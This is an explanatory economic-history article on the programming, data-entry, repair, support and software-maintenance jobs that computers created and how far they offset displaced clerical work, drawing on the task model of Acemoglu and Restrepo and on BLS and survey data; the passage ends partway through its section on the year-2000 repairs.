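# Jobs created by computers at work: programming, maintenance and data roles, and how far they offset the jobs computers displaced

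## Displacement, reinstatement and the jobs computers created

Computerisation, the introduction of digital computers and software into work that people did by hand or with simpler machines, reached American offices in the 1950s. Computers took over part of the calculating, sorting and record-keeping that clerks had done, and employers then needed people to write programs, run and repair the machines, and prepare the data. The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019) write in *Automation and New Tasks* that software and computers replaced labour in some white-collar tasks but also created new ones, including programming, the design and maintenance of high-tech equipment, database design and analysis, and computer security. They call this return of labour through new tasks reinstatement. Computers clearly both removed and created work, but it is much harder to establish how the amounts compare.

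The Census Bureau installed a computer in 1951 to help compile the 1950 census, and the first business installation followed in 1954, according to *Automation and Employment Opportunities for Office Workers* (Paschell and Willis, 1958), a US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) bulletin. A large system then cost more than a million dollars to buy or at least $25,000 a month to rent, so the early users were mostly government agencies, insurers, utilities and big manufacturers. Employers had installed about 1,000 medium and large systems by early 1958. *Computer Manpower Outlook* (Critchlow, DiCesare and colleagues, 1974), another BLS bulletin, put the number of computers above 100,000. Personal computers then brought computing to workers' desks. A quarter of US workers used a computer keyboard at work in 1984 and nearly half did in 1993, according to *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?*,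 a research summary for the National Bureau of Economic Research. By October 2003, 55.5% of workers used a computer on the job and 41.7% used the internet or email there, according to the BLS's *Computer and Internet Use at Work in 2003* (2005).

### Tasks and the three effects

A task is a unit of work that a person or a machine can do, and a job is a bundle of tasks. Computers rarely took over every task in a job. In a large insurance company of the 1950s, a computer could prepare premium notices, compute dividends and work out agents' commissions. Clerks still numbered, typed and filed the policies, checked that work for accuracy and changed policyholders' addresses, as Paschell and Willis describe. So the number of jobs a firm lost depended partly on how it regrouped the remaining tasks into jobs.

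Acemoglu and Restrepo separate three effects on the demand for labour:

- The displacement effect is the fall in demand when machines take over tasks that people did.
- The productivity effect is the rise in demand that comes from cheaper production and larger output. A firm that produces more needs more people in the tasks it has not automated.
- The reinstatement effect is the rise in demand when new tasks appear that people do better or more cheaply than machines.

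Automation can raise or lower total demand for labor, because its displacement effect reduces demand while its productivity effect increases it. New tasks raise demand through both a reinstatement effect and a productivity effect of their own.

An employer's wage bill equals value added multiplied by the labour share, which is the part of that value that goes to workers. In this framework, automation by itself always lowers the labour share, so it can raise the wage bill only if value added grows enough to compensate.

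The same pattern appeared earlier, when American farms mechanised. The labour share in agriculture fell from 33% to 17% between about 1850 and 1870. Business moved towards industry, which used more labour for each dollar of value, a shift Acemoglu and Restrepo call a composition effect. The labour share within industry also rose, from 47% in 1850 to 55% by 1890. The new jobs that absorbed labour included factory work and, somewhat later, clerical work. Clerks were 1 in 20 American workers in 1910 and 1 in 8 by 1950. The routine office tasks that computers took over had therefore been a large part of this earlier reinstatement.

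### The model, with numbers

Acemoglu and Restrepo place all of an industry's tasks on a line from *N* − 1 to *N*, ordered so that labour's advantage over capital grows towards *N*. Capital (machines and software) does the tasks up to a point *I*, and labour does the rest. Automation raises *I*, while new tasks raise *N*. Because the line is always one unit long, each new task at the top replaces an old one at the bottom.

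How the labour share responds depends on the elasticity of substitution, a measure of how easily buyers can replace one task with another when prices change. In the simplest case the elasticity is one. Each task then keeps a fixed share of spending whatever it costs, and

labour share = *N* − *I*.

If *N* = 1 and *I* = 0.4, labour does the tasks from 0.4 to 1, and the labour share is 0.60. If computers then take over another tenth of the tasks, *I* rises to 0.5 and the labour share falls to 0.50. If the computers also create work for programmers, operators and database staff, and this work raises *N* to 1.03, the labour share rises to 0.53. The new tasks offset three of the ten percentage points lost to automation.

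With the labour share down from 0.60 to 0.53, output has to grow by about 13% before the total wage bill returns to its starting level. Without the new tasks, the labour share would be 0.50 and output would have to grow by 20%. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate how new tasks can partly offset displacement by reducing the growth that the productivity effect has to supply.

Where could growth of 13% or 20% come from? Automation raises output in the model because a firm pays less for the same task. If the stocks of labour and capital stay fixed and the elasticity is one, the formula in the authors' appendix simplifies to

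proportional gain in output ≈ share of tasks automated × ln(cost with labour ÷ cost with capital).

Suppose the computer does its new tenth of the tasks for 20% less than the clerks cost. Output grows by only about 2%, and without new tasks the wage bill falls by about 15%. To raise output by the full 20%, the computer would have to do those tasks at roughly a sixth of the clerks' cost. Acemoglu and Restrepo call machines that save only a little "so-so technologies", and argue that these threaten wages and employment more than brilliant ones do. Their example is automated customer service, which displaced people without saving much.

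For pure arithmetic, early computers far exceeded the sixfold mark. Paschell and Willis cite a large computer at a government installation that could do a year's work for one person with a desk calculator in about half an hour. At a rent of $25,000 a month, and assuming ordinary office hours, that half hour cost less than $100. But most clerical work was not pure arithmetic, and the rent did not cover the wages of the people who wrote the programs and punched the cards.

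Two of the model's simplifications affect the example. The elasticity is probably a little below one (Acemoglu and Restrepo use 0.8 in their own estimates), but this makes little difference here. At 0.8, a 10% rise in wages relative to the price of capital, with both adjusted for productivity, moves a labour share of 0.60 to only about 0.605. The assumption that new tasks replace old ones matters more. In an alternative version in the appendix, new tasks are added to the old ones, and the labour share in the example recovers to 0.53/1.03, or about 0.515. Output then has to grow by about 17%. This version may fit programming better, since a firm with a computer still needed its payroll worked out and now needed the program as well.

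Economists still use the idea to think about automation, including automation by AI. In *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026), the labour share settles at about 40% if no new tasks appear and about 60% if new tasks balance automation. The strength of the new tasks is an input to the simulation, so the 20-point gap shows how much the result depends on that assumption, not which outcome is more likely.

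The computer fits the model awkwardly because the model treats *I* and *N* as separate, while the computer changed both. A firm that moved its billing to a computer also had to hire people to program and run it, and their wages were part of the cost of automating. Hiring more programmers per computer therefore meant more reinstatement but a smaller saving. At equal pay, a firm that hired as many computer staff as it displaced clerks would have saved nothing on wages and would still have had to pay for the machine. If firms had bought computers only to cut costs, one would expect the new jobs inside a firm to fall short of the old ones. But employers also bought them to handle more data and to produce reports that they could not have had in time before, and this extra work could have led to a fuller offset within the same firm.

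### The computer jobs of 1970

By 1970, there was enough of this work for BLS to count it. Critchlow and colleagues found about 765,000 jobs in five occupations, more than four times the number at the start of the 1960s.

| Occupation | Main work | Jobs in 1970 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypunch operators | Typed data onto punched cards for a machine to read | 300,000 | 39.2% |
| Programmers | Turned a problem into flow charts and code | 176,500 | 23.1% |
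| Computer and peripheral equipment operators | Ran the console, the printers and other attached machines | 150,000 | 19.6% |
| Systems analysts | Studied a procedure and designed how a computer would carry it out | 102,700 | 13.4% |
| Repairers | Installed and serviced the hardware | 36,000 | 4.7% |
| Total | | 765,200 | 100% |

In 1970, 450,000 computer jobs, nearly three in five, were in data entry and machine operation rather than programming. High school graduates usually held these jobs, and much of the work resembled the clerical work around it. A keypunch machine, for example, worked rather like an electric typewriter.

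The mix of computer jobs varied with the size of the installation. BLS staff surveyed computer users and sorted them by the monthly rental value of their equipment. Keypunch operators made up 37.1% of the computer staff at small sites (up to $5,000 a month) and 23.0% at large ones (over $40,000). Systems analysts made up 2.4% at small sites and 12.9% at large ones. Small sites often had no analyst because the manager or a programmer did the analysis along with their other work.

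The main test for including a job in the total of 765,200 was whether it resulted from the presence of the computer itself. This left out people who built or sold computers for the manufacturers, as well as engineers, sales clerks and others who used a computer as a tool in some other job. The total is therefore too low as a measure of all the work that computers created. The table also has no line for managers of electronic data processing (EDP), as business computing was then called, though some of them did the programming at small sites.

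The count may also be too high. Many large offices used machines to sort and tabulate punched cards before they had computers. When these firms switched to computers, they usually kept their keypunch operators to prepare the input, according to Paschell and Willis. A keypunch operator who prepared cards for a tabulating machine in 1950 and for a computer in 1970 had a computer job by the BLS test, but computerisation had not created a new task for her. Since keypunch operators were by far the largest group, excluding such operators could lower the total considerably.

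As computers spread through workplaces, it became harder to separate the jobs they created from other jobs. In October 2003, 16.4% of the 77 million Americans who used a computer at work, or more than 12 million people, told the Bureau of Labor Statistics that they used it for programming. Many of them surely had other job titles. Counts of occupations miss these new tasks, but Acemoglu and Restrepo include them in their concept of reinstatement, which also covers more specialised work in existing occupations, such as that of administrative assistants and loan application analysts.

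Some of the new jobs also arose outside the industries where computers displaced workers. In 1970, finance, insurance and real estate had about 15% of the computers and 50,000 of the keypunch operators, but only 291 of the 36,000 repairers. Nearly all of the repairers worked in services, manufacturing and trade. An insurer that computerised its billing therefore created keypunch work in its own offices and repair work at other companies, so a study of the insurer alone would miss the repairers.

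### Three questions that people often merge

The claim that computers "created jobs" can mean that new roles appeared, that the new roles were as numerous as the jobs lost, or that the people who lost work got the new roles. Each claim needs different evidence, and one can be true while the next is false.

There is plenty of early evidence that new roles appeared. In 1958, Paschell and Willis listed console operators, coding clerks and tape librarians alongside programmers and systems analysts. The boundaries between these jobs were loose, and many firms had no coding clerks because their programmers did the coding. The job titles alone also don't show how many people held each job or how long it would last.

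The offset compares the jobs or wages that computer roles added with those that computers displaced. Any estimate of it has to specify a firm or an economy, a period, and whether it measures jobs or wages. The last choice matters because one programmer who earns as much as two clerks can replace their combined wages but only half their jobs. Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model covers changes in the total wage bill, but not how those changes divide between pay and employment. They estimate that new tasks roughly balanced automation in the United States from 1947 to 1987 and fell short of it afterwards, but their estimates include new tasks of every kind, not just those in computer roles.

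The losses are harder to count than the gains because a census counts programmers but not the clerks whom firms never hired because they bought computers. American clerical employment was still growing in the late 1950s, and Paschell and Willis expected computers to slow that growth rather than reverse it. Any figure for displaced jobs therefore depends on a guess about how many clerks employers would have wanted without the machines.

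The model can't show whether displaced workers got the new jobs, because it treats labour as a single quantity. New tasks could bring the labour share back to 0.60 even if every displaced clerk stayed out of work and other people did the programming. In the 1950s there was some reason for optimism, since employers could easily train typists as keypunch operators and could retrain tabulating-machine operators to run computers. But *Adjustments to the Introduction of Office Automation* (Weinberg 1960), a BLS study of 20 offices, found that employment in the affected units fell by about 25% within a year, and that only 52 of the 915 people in the new computer posts were workers whose jobs the change had directly affected.

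## Programming and systems analysis

The new computer jobs existed because of the clerical jobs that the machines had changed. A computer delivered in the 1950s could not do a payroll until someone had found out what the payroll clerks did, including the things they did without thinking, and turned it into instructions that the machine could follow literally.

A clerk can work from loose instructions and ask the foreman if a time card has no date on it. A program needs either an instruction for that case or a rule for passing such cards to a person. Payroll had many exceptions, in overtime, tax, union dues, holidays and bonuses, but it looked like a good first job for a computer because it was done every week, covered the whole company and involved a lot of arithmetic. In 1954 General Electric put a payroll on a Univac, one of the first computers sold to businesses. The company advertised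 that such a machine could pay for itself by running the payroll of 5,000 employees for two hours a day. Its own payroll program had 80,000 instructions and took 36 hours to run.

### A payroll, from manual procedure to working program

Paschell and Willis use the example of a payroll to explain what programmers did in 1958. They divide programming into four steps: analysing the problem, drawing a flow chart, writing the instructions and testing them. Firms also had to convert their old records and run the old and new systems side by side for a while.

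The programmer first studied the manual procedure, looking at how clerks prepared the payroll records and talking to staff at all levels about which reports the company needed and when. In some offices a systems analyst (or "methods analyst") did most of this work and advised on whether a computer could handle the operation efficiently.

The design was a flow chart that put the operations in logical order. Part of it might read: take the next employee's card; if the hours are 40 or fewer, multiply them by the hourly rate; if there are more, pay the first 40 at the hourly rate and the rest at one and a half times that rate; subtract tax; add the result to the year's total; go back for the next card. An employee who worked 46 hours at $2 an hour would earn $80 plus $18, before tax. A clerk would notice a card that showed 460 hours, but the machine would calculate pay from it unless someone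 had thought to add a check to the chart.

The small memories of early computers made the design harder. They held only a few thousand characters, for instructions and data together, so a payroll had to be split into dozens of runs, each of which read one file and wrote another. One company's payroll took 90 runs. Dividing the work this way was officially the analyst's task, but only someone who knew how to program could judge how much would fit into each run.

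The programmer then wrote the detailed instructions, usually many hundreds and sometimes thousands. On a big job, a senior programmer divided the program among a team. A coding clerk, if the firm had one, translated the instructions into the machine's own code, and a keypunch operator punched the code onto cards. The programmer then did trial runs to find and correct mistakes. Paschell and Willis estimated that the whole process took from a few months to more than a year, and the finished instructions could fill several bulky volumes.

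Keypunch operators did most of the work of converting the records. They typed every employee's details onto cards, often twice as a check, and other staff had to resolve the errors and gaps found in the paper files. Conversion could take more hours of work than all the other steps combined. One insurance company spent $12 million preparing its files.

Most companies ran the clerical and computer systems in parallel for several months, and sometimes for a year or more. Clerks kept doing all or part of the work alongside the computer until the firm trusted the results, so the firm was paying clerks and programmers at once. The new jobs therefore came before the displacement, and anyone who counted employees during this period would have found that computers had added jobs and removed hardly any.

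The work did not end there, since tax rules and pay agreements kept changing and the program had to change with them.

### How programming became an occupation

Paschell and Willis write that "several thousand" programmers worked in the United States in 1958. Their staffing figures are consistent with that. A company with one large computer might employ 10 to 30 programmers, or more, and a company with a medium-sized one only two or three. With 200 large and 800 medium-sized systems installed, the total would be roughly 3,600 to 8,400. Yet IBM alone trained more than 14,000 people for programming work in 1957. Either the estimate was low, or many trainees programmed only part of the time or went back to their old jobs.

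Hardly anyone could have studied programming beforehand, so employers picked people from their own staff who knew the work being computerized, often from the accounting department. Candidates took an aptitude test and then spent a few weeks at the computer manufacturer's school. In 1957, junior programmers started at $3,600 to $5,400 a year, and senior ones could earn $7,000 to $12,000.

In principle, the analyst designed the system, the programmer worked out the details and the coder translated them into code. In practice, telling a coder exactly what to write took about as much effort as writing it, so many firms had no coders. The line between analyst and programmer lasted longer, partly because "analyst" carried more status and better pay, and some firms gave the title to people who were really programmers. When Critchlow and colleagues surveyed computer sites for their 1974 bulletin,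 about one in ten of the people doing either job had the combined title of "programmer-analyst". Because the two jobs overlapped, counts of each have been imprecise from the start.

This small trade became a large occupation in the 1960s. The number of computers installed in the United States rose from about 5,400 to more than 74,000 over the decade, according to Ensmenger's *The Cosa Nostra of the Data Processing Industry* (2010). Employment in the five computer occupations only roughly quadrupled, so staff per computer fell from about 35 to about 10. Many of the newer machines were smaller, so this ratio isn't a clean measure of productivity, but the figures show that employment can grow quickly even as each machine needs fewer people.

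Colleges could not keep up with the demand for programmers and analysts. American institutions awarded 2,388 bachelor's degrees in computer and information sciences in 1970–71, while Critchlow and colleagues expected nearly 20,000 openings a year in the two occupations. Private computer schools filled some of the gap, but critics accused some of them of using substandard teachers and obsolete equipment.

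The benefit to employers is less clear. In 1969 American firms spent $7 billion on computers and related equipment and another $14 billion on computer staff and materials. Many had successfully computerised clerical work like payroll, then moved on to harder tasks, such as controlling production or optimising inventory. Ensmenger recounts that in 1968 the consulting firm McKinsey reported that computer efforts were in trouble at all but a few exceptional companies. A survey that year found that only half of corporate users were convinced their investment had paid off. By then people in the industry spoke of a "software crisis", meaning that large programs came in late, over budget and full of errors.

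Programmers' wages count as reinstatement even if the program they write never works. But a program that doesn't work has no productivity effect, so the rest of the firm gains nothing from the new jobs.

### Co-invention: why the work came back at every firm

Payroll was about as standard as business applications got, but pay rules, records and reports still differed from one company to the next, which made it hard to sell everyone the same program. People did share programs to some extent, and firms already had libraries of tested ones in 1958.

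Bresnahan and Greenstein (1996), in *Technical Progress and Co-invention in Computing and in the Uses of Computers*, use the term co-invention for the inventing that users must do to make a technology serve their own business. A manufacturer designs a computer once, but an airline must then work out how to take reservations on it and a bank how to keep accounts, and the next bank must repeat much of that work. When they wrote, tens of thousands of large systems were running in the United States, and no two were exactly alike. Hardware had historically taken only a fifth to a quarter of the budget of a typical central computing facility, and the rest went on everything else, including staff.

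Bresnahan and Greenstein's main evidence comes from a period when firms had to do the work a second time. In the late 1980s, networks linking personal computers to small shared machines ("client/server" systems) began to look cheaper and easier to use than mainframes, the big central computers. They used surveys covering more than half of the country's large-scale computing users to see which sites switched, and when. Technologists had expected a fairly quick switch, but it was slow. At first, companies even kept adding mainframe capacity, though more slowly than before.

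The cost of co-invention fitted the data better than two popular explanations, neither of which the data supported: that manufacturers had locked their customers in, and that computer departments were obstructing the change to protect themselves. This cost was highest where a site's applications were complex or unusual, and software tools on the market could not easily reduce it. The study covers how fast firms adopted a technology, not how many people they employed, but it helps explain why better hardware did not put programmers out of work. After a big change in hardware, they had to rebuild applications that had been running well.

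Bresnahan and Yin (2016), in *Adoption of New Information and Communications Technologies in the Workplace Today*, found much the same pattern in firms' use of mobile devices, cloud computing and large data sets. They argue that most innovation in information technology happens outside the technology sector, in the firms that use it. They also describe how one application leads to another. For example, a company builds a system that lets buyers check the status of an order. Over time the system builds up a record of deliveries, so someone can write a program that works out which suppliers deliver on time. Someone else can then use those results to build a system that advises the purchasing staff on whom to order from. Each stage needs people, such as systems analysts, who understand both the business and the data.

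Bresnahan and Yin say that firms gained little from removing billing clerks, who were few and relatively low-paid, and much more from the better service that a billing database made possible. That is plausible for a firm in 2016 but harder to believe of an insurer in 1958, when about one American worker in seven was a clerk.

Bresnahan (2025, *Information technology use and economic growth*) argues that growth has been slow in the information age because the co-invention of useful applications lags behind the invention of the technology. If so, the slow, laborious adaptation that kept programmers and analysts employed also held back the productivity effect.

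Firms kept paying for software of their own even as ready-made products improved, as we would expect if adaptation mattered this much. Bessen and Righi (2019), in *Shocking Technology*, report that software written for a single firm, whether by its own staff or on commission, rose from 33% of US investment in computers, peripherals and software in 1985 to 55% by the late 2010s. In 2016 this spending came to $250.4 billion. In one of their examples, Danske Bank, a large Danish bank, already had an effective computer platform but hired many developers in 2007 because it had bought a group of Baltic banks and had to fit their systems into its own.

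Falling computer prices explain part of the rise from 33% to 55%, though. Suppose a firm spent $33 on its own software in 1985 and $67 on hardware and packaged programs. If cheaper computers later cut the $67 to $27, the custom share would reach 55% without any extra programming. The rise is therefore good evidence that packages did not drive out custom software, but weaker evidence that firms wrote more of it.

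### The forecast of 1974

The Bureau of Labor Statistics had expected packaged programs to matter more. For the 1974 bulletin, Critchlow and colleagues interviewed officials at seven computer manufacturers, who generally predicted less demand for programmers. Programming languages were getting easier, and managers might soon use them without a programmer's help. Packaged programs would cover more applications. Manufacturers could build common functions into the hardware, and some were developing software that could write simpler programs. These changes would reduce the hours of programming needed per application. As early as 1958, Paschell and Willis had noted that program libraries and "automatic programming" had already removed some of the routine work.

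Most of the manufacturers also mentioned as an obstacle that many of their customers thought their requirements too specialised for standard programs. This is the co-invention argument that Bresnahan and Greenstein made about twenty years later.

The bulletin projected that employment would keep growing, but more slowly. The number of programmers would rise by 42% between 1970 and 1980, to 250,000, and the number of systems analysts by 61%, to 165,000. The projected growth was faster for analysts because the BLS staff blamed many of the failures of the 1960s on poor analysis and design, and expected employers to want more analysis and design work.

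The forecast for programmers is hard to judge because official counts for 1980 differ. The census, which surveyed households, found roughly 300,000 programmers, while BLS estimates from employers' reports put the number nearer 230,000. Both found about 200,000 systems analysts. The forecast for analysts was therefore clearly too low, and the one for programmers was either slightly high or much too low. In *Evaluating the 1980 projections of occupational employment*, Carey and Kasunic (1982) had a similar problem with earlier BLS projections, made in 1970. Those projections were accurate for professional occupations as a group, but because classifications had changed, Carey and Kasunic could compare fewer than half of 160 individual occupations.

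Growth slowed after the 1960s, as the bulletin had predicted. The slowdown is only weak evidence of the effect of languages and packages, because the bulletin also gave other reasons for it. The economy had weakened in 1970, and many of the organisations that could use a computer already had one.

The 1980s provided much stronger evidence against the idea that demand would moderate. By 1990 BLS counted about 565,000 programmers and more than 460,000 systems analysts (a group that by then included computer scientists). BLS had anticipated some of this growth. Silvestri, Lukasiewicz and Einstein (1983), in *Occupational employment projections through 1995*, expected high technology to spur the growth of computer occupations. But Rosenthal (1992), in *Evaluating the 1990 projections of occupational employment*, found that most of the occupations BLS had expected to grow rapidly grew faster than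 projected.

### How easier programming can mean more programmers

The manufacturers were right that programming would get easier. They may have been wrong to infer that fewer hours per program would mean fewer programmers, because they didn't consider how many more programs people would want at a lower price.

Suppose that programmers' pay is the only cost of software, and that its price falls in step with their productivity. The elasticity of demand is roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Then

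number of programmers ∝ (output per programmer)^(elasticity − 1).

If better languages double what each programmer can produce, the price of a program halves. With a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, customers want about 2.8 times as much software, and 41% more programmers are needed to write it. With an elasticity of 0.5, they want only 1.4 times as much, and 29% fewer programmers are needed. With an elasticity of 1, the number of programmers stays the same. Bessen and Righi derive the same relationship for a firm's whole workforce in a study of how employment changes after firms hire many developers.

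Programmers' pay is only part of the cost of an application. Suppose programming makes up half the cost and hardware the other half. Doubling programmers' productivity then cuts the total cost by a quarter. Even with an elasticity of demand of 1.5, demand rises by only 54%, and the number of programmers falls by 23%. The elasticity would have to be about 2.4 to keep them all employed. But if the price of hardware also halves, the total cost halves and, with an elasticity of 1.5, the number of programmers rises by 41%.

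Hardware prices fell enormously as programming jobs grew, and cheaper computers may have caused most of that growth. The growth therefore does not prove that demand for software is elastic enough to prevent job losses when only programming tools improve. Demand may also become less elastic. Bessen and Righi cite earlier work by Bessen which found that this happened in industries that went through heavy productivity growth. Once customers have most of the software they want, another fall in its price may lead to fewer programming jobs.

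### When programmers became developers

Anyone who looks up "computer programmers" in recent US statistics will find an occupation that seems to have collapsed. Around 2000, the official classification began to list software engineers, whom it later renamed software developers, separately from programmers. Broadly, a programmer in this scheme writes and tests code to specifications that someone else has drawn up, while a developer also studies what users need and designs the software. It is close to the old line between coding and analysis, which firms had trouble keeping to in the 1950s. The BLS figures, rounded for the later years, look like this:

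| Occupation | 1970 | Forecast for 1980 | 2000 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 176,500 | 250,000 | 585,000 | 147,000 |
| Software developers (in 2000, "software engineers") | not listed | not listed | 697,000 | 1,595,000 |
| Systems analysts | 102,700 | 165,000 | 431,000 | 531,000 |
| Total | 279,200 | 415,000 | 1,713,000 | 2,273,000 |

Between 2000 and 2022 the number of programmers fell by 75%, while the number of programmers and developers combined rose by 36%. When an employer retitles a programmer as a developer, the count of programmers falls and the count of developers rises, even if the work stays the same. Some programming jobs were probably lost rather than retitled, since coding to someone else's specification is the easiest part of the job to send abroad or automate, but the totals can't show how many.

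The split also makes comparisons with the early years misleading. The programmer whom Paschell and Willis described interviewed the payroll staff, designed the procedure, wrote the instructions and tested them. Statisticians in 2022 would most likely have classified that person as a software developer. The 176,500 programmers of 1970 should therefore be compared with the 1.74 million programmers and developers of 2022, about ten times as many. With systems analysts included, the increase is about eightfold, over a period in which total US employment roughly doubled. The 2022 figures date from just before AI systems took over much of the coding.

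## Keeping hardware and software running

A finished payroll program still needed a working computer and someone to keep the program up to date, and both needs created jobs. Repair work grows with the number of machines in use and shrinks as they become more reliable or too cheap to be worth repairing. Programs need updating because laws, businesses and the other systems they connect to keep changing, and better hardware does little to reduce this work.

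### Repairing the machines

The number of repairers that an economy needs is roughly

repairers = machines in use × yearly repair hours per machine ÷ yearly hours per repairer.

If there are ten times as many machines but each needs a twentieth as much repair time, half as many repairers can look after them.

Around 1970 the number of computers was growing fast, and the country had 36,000 repairers, about one for every two computers. Critchlow and colleagues forecast 72,600 repairers by 1980, the fastest growth in any of the five computer occupations. They expected manufacturers to keep producing a lot of equipment, installations to become more complex, and computers to spread to more places. Computers in more places would need more repairers, because a repairer with customers in ten towns spends much of the week travelling.

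The number of repairers kept growing long after 1980. The National Research Council's *Building a Workforce for the Information Economy* (2001) gives a household-survey figure of about 336,000 data processing equipment repairers in 1999, more than nine times the number in 1970. But the number of computers had grown far more. The Bureau of Labor Statistics data series *Computer, automated teller, and office machine repairers occupations* shows about 233,000 repairers in 2003, including people who fix cash machines and copiers. That was one for every 330 of the 77 million Americans who used a computer at work that year.

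Falling computer prices also changed repair work. When a computer cost more than a million dollars, almost any repair was worth making. In May 2023 the average repairer earned $23.22 an hour, so a new $500 laptop cost about the same as 22 hours of repair wages, not counting parts and overheads.

The same series peaked at 336,000 in 2005 and had fallen to 240,000 by 2013. How far the occupation has shrunk since then depends on the survey. Employers reported 77,580 repairers in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Employment and Wages, May 2023*, which excludes the self-employed. For 2024, the careers page *Computer, Automated Teller, and Office Machine Repairers* gives a BLS figure of about 73,000, while Data USA's *Computer, automated teller, & office machine repairers* gives about 133,000. Even the higher figure is about 60% below the 1999 figure, though the official definition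 of the occupation changed between those years.

More than half of the repairers in the 2023 employer survey worked for electronics retailers or equipment wholesalers. As in 1970, few worked for the firms whose clerical work computers had taken over.

### From repair to support

Personal computers and networks brought problems that repairing hardware couldn't solve, such as two programs that conflict or a user who doesn't know how to connect to the printer. The National Research Council distinguishes people who create computer systems from people who install, configure and support systems that others have created. The second group includes help-desk staff, network installers and network administrators as well as hardware repairers. Some of their work is simple, such as taking a caller through a checklist to find out why a modem won't dial, but getting a new network of servers and routers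 to work takes much more technical knowledge.

By the late 1990s, these support jobs probably employed more people than repair did. Adding computer support specialists and programmers' aides to the 1998 employer count of core computer occupations raises the total from 1.65 million to 2.17 million, so these two groups had about 520,000 workers. The count is rough because the official categories had not kept up with the work. The National Research Council notes that census coders may have classed some help-desk staff as programmers, and that they put systems administrators in a general category for managers.

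Veld and Krogstie (2019), in *Information Systems Development and Evolution*, combined two surveys carried out in Norway around the end of 2013, with usable answers from about 270 organisations. User support took 19% of the computer departments' working time, and keeping systems running from day to day took another 23%. Developing new systems took only 17%. At the organisations in the main survey, the average department had 13.6 full-time staff, of whom 4.2 were programmers or analysts.

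One likely reason is that the systems had many more users. The organisations surveyed had an average of 541 users in 1993 and more than 92,000 in 2013, nearly all of them outside the organisation. A few very large systems probably account for much of the 2013 average, but the increase is still large. Customers using a system at home have to contact someone when they have trouble, because they can't ask a colleague as a clerk could in 1993.

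### Why finished programs need work

Software maintenance means changing a program after it has gone into use. The standard classification has three types:

- Corrective maintenance fixes faults, such as an overtime calculation that goes wrong in weeks with a holiday.
- Adaptive maintenance keeps a program usable when its surroundings change, for example when the bank that receives the payroll file wants it in a new format.
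- Perfective maintenance improves the program. It covers new functions that users ask for, as well as faster running, better documentation and code that is easier to change.

Maintenance work accumulates as a firm writes more programs. Suppose that every ten person-years of programming create one person-year of upkeep annually, and that the firm never retires a program. A team of ten spends its first year writing new programs. In the second year, one of them has to maintain the first year's programs, leaving nine to write new ones. After seven years, more than half of the team is doing upkeep. To keep ten people on new programs throughout, the firm would need 20 staff after ten years.

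The best-known measurement comes from Lientz and Swanson at the University of California, Los Angeles, who ran a pilot study of 69 organisations and then surveyed 487 from late 1977. According to DZone's *Lientz and Swanson on Software Maintenance*, which draws on their 1980 book, development and systems staff spent about half their time on maintenance, and more in larger companies. Enhancements for users took 41.8% of the maintenance effort, while emergency fixes and routine debugging together took 21.7%. Later writers often quote the pilot's breakdown as if it came from the main survey. If programmers and analysts across the country divided their time in the same way, maintenance was equivalent to more than 200,000 full-time jobs by 1980, about three times the number of repairers that BLS had forecast for that year.

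Lientz and Swanson also asked managers what made maintenance difficult. In *Problems in application software maintenance*, they grouped the answers into six underlying factors, and users' lack of knowledge accounted for about 60% of the variation the answers shared. This fits with the large share of maintenance work that went to enhancements, since much of the work came from users who were still finding out what they wanted the system to do.

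### Has the maintenance share grown?

Later surveys have asked similar questions, so it is possible to follow the share over time. Veld and Krogstie collect the results:

| Year and country | Organisations | Maintenance, % of all work | Development, % of all work | Other work, % | Maintenance as % of maintenance and development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1977, US | 487 | 49 | 43 | 8 | 53 |
| 1990, US | 52 | 58 | 35 | 7 | 62 |
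| 1993, Norway | 53 | 40 | 30 | 30 | 59 |
| 1998, Norway | 52 | 42 | 17 | 42 | 73 |
| 2003, Norway | 54 | 37 | 22 | 41 | 66 |
| 2008, Norway | 77 | 35 | 21 | 44 | 66 |
| 2013, Norway | about 270 | 41 | 17 | 43 | 73 |

(In the Norwegian rows the last column seems to average each organisation's own ratio, so it doesn't quite match the columns before it.)

Maintenance took up a smaller share of all computer work in 2013 than in 1977, as the third column shows. The ratio in the last column rose because development's share fell much further, from 43% to 17%.

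Some of that development had moved to other companies. Norwegian computer departments had built 58% of their organisations' main systems in 1993, but only 13% in 2013. Outside firms had developed 31% of the systems in 2013, and 42% were packages that the organisation or a supplier had adjusted. When a firm buys a package, the supplier has done the development, but the buyer does much of the work of adapting it and keeping it running. Surveys of organisations that use software therefore probably overstate maintenance as a share of all programming in the economy.

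The samples also differ from year to year, and the American and Norwegian rows may not cover the same staff. IT managers filled in the forms, often from memory. Veld and Krogstie cite a 1994 study by Jørgensen, which found that managers who guessed instead of consulting good records overstated the time spent fixing faults. The exact percentages are uncertain, but maintenance makes up more than half of the combined total in every survey in the table.

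A bigger difficulty is that "maintenance" includes enhancements that let users do something new, while a "new" system may only replace an old one. Veld and Krogstie therefore regroup the figures. They count fixes, adaptations, technical improvements and replacement systems as upkeep, and enhancements and systems for new purposes as evolution. Upkeep, which preserves what an organisation's software can already do, rose from 44% of development and maintenance work in 1993 to 65% in 2013. Of the 96 systems under development in the main 2013 survey, 58 were replacements.

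### Upkeep in the national accounts

Statisticians also have to separate software development from routine upkeep when they measure investment. Since 1999 the US national accounts have counted business and government spending on software as investment, as the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Recognition of Business and Government Expenditures for Software as Investment* describes. This includes programs that a firm's own staff write for its own use. Nobody sells these programs, so statisticians estimate their value from the cost of employing the people who write them. They leave out routine upkeep because it is a running cost.

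Statisticians have traditionally used a rule of thumb that counts about half of programmers' and systems analysts' time as investment, close to the proportion Lientz and Swanson found. A company that spends $10 million a year on in-house programming therefore adds about $5 million to measured software investment. The figure would be the same if its staff stopped writing new programs and spent all their time repairing old ones.

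The rule is a reasonable way to estimate total investment when nobody has yearly records of how programmers spend their time. But estimated in-house software investment then depends on the number of programmers and their pay, and can't reflect a shift from writing software to maintaining it.

### The year-2000 repairs

The need for upkeep can also rise suddenly. To save space, many early programs stored years as two digits. In 1999 such a program could calculate the years of service of an employee hired in 1965 as 99 − 65, or 34. In 2000 it would get 00 − 65, or −65.

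Each correction was usually simple. A programmer could store the year as four digits, or add a rule that treated, say, 00 to 29 as 2000 to 2029. The hard part was finding every date in programs whose authors had often left, and then testing those programs with all the systems that exchanged data with them. Every organisation also faced the same fixed deadline.

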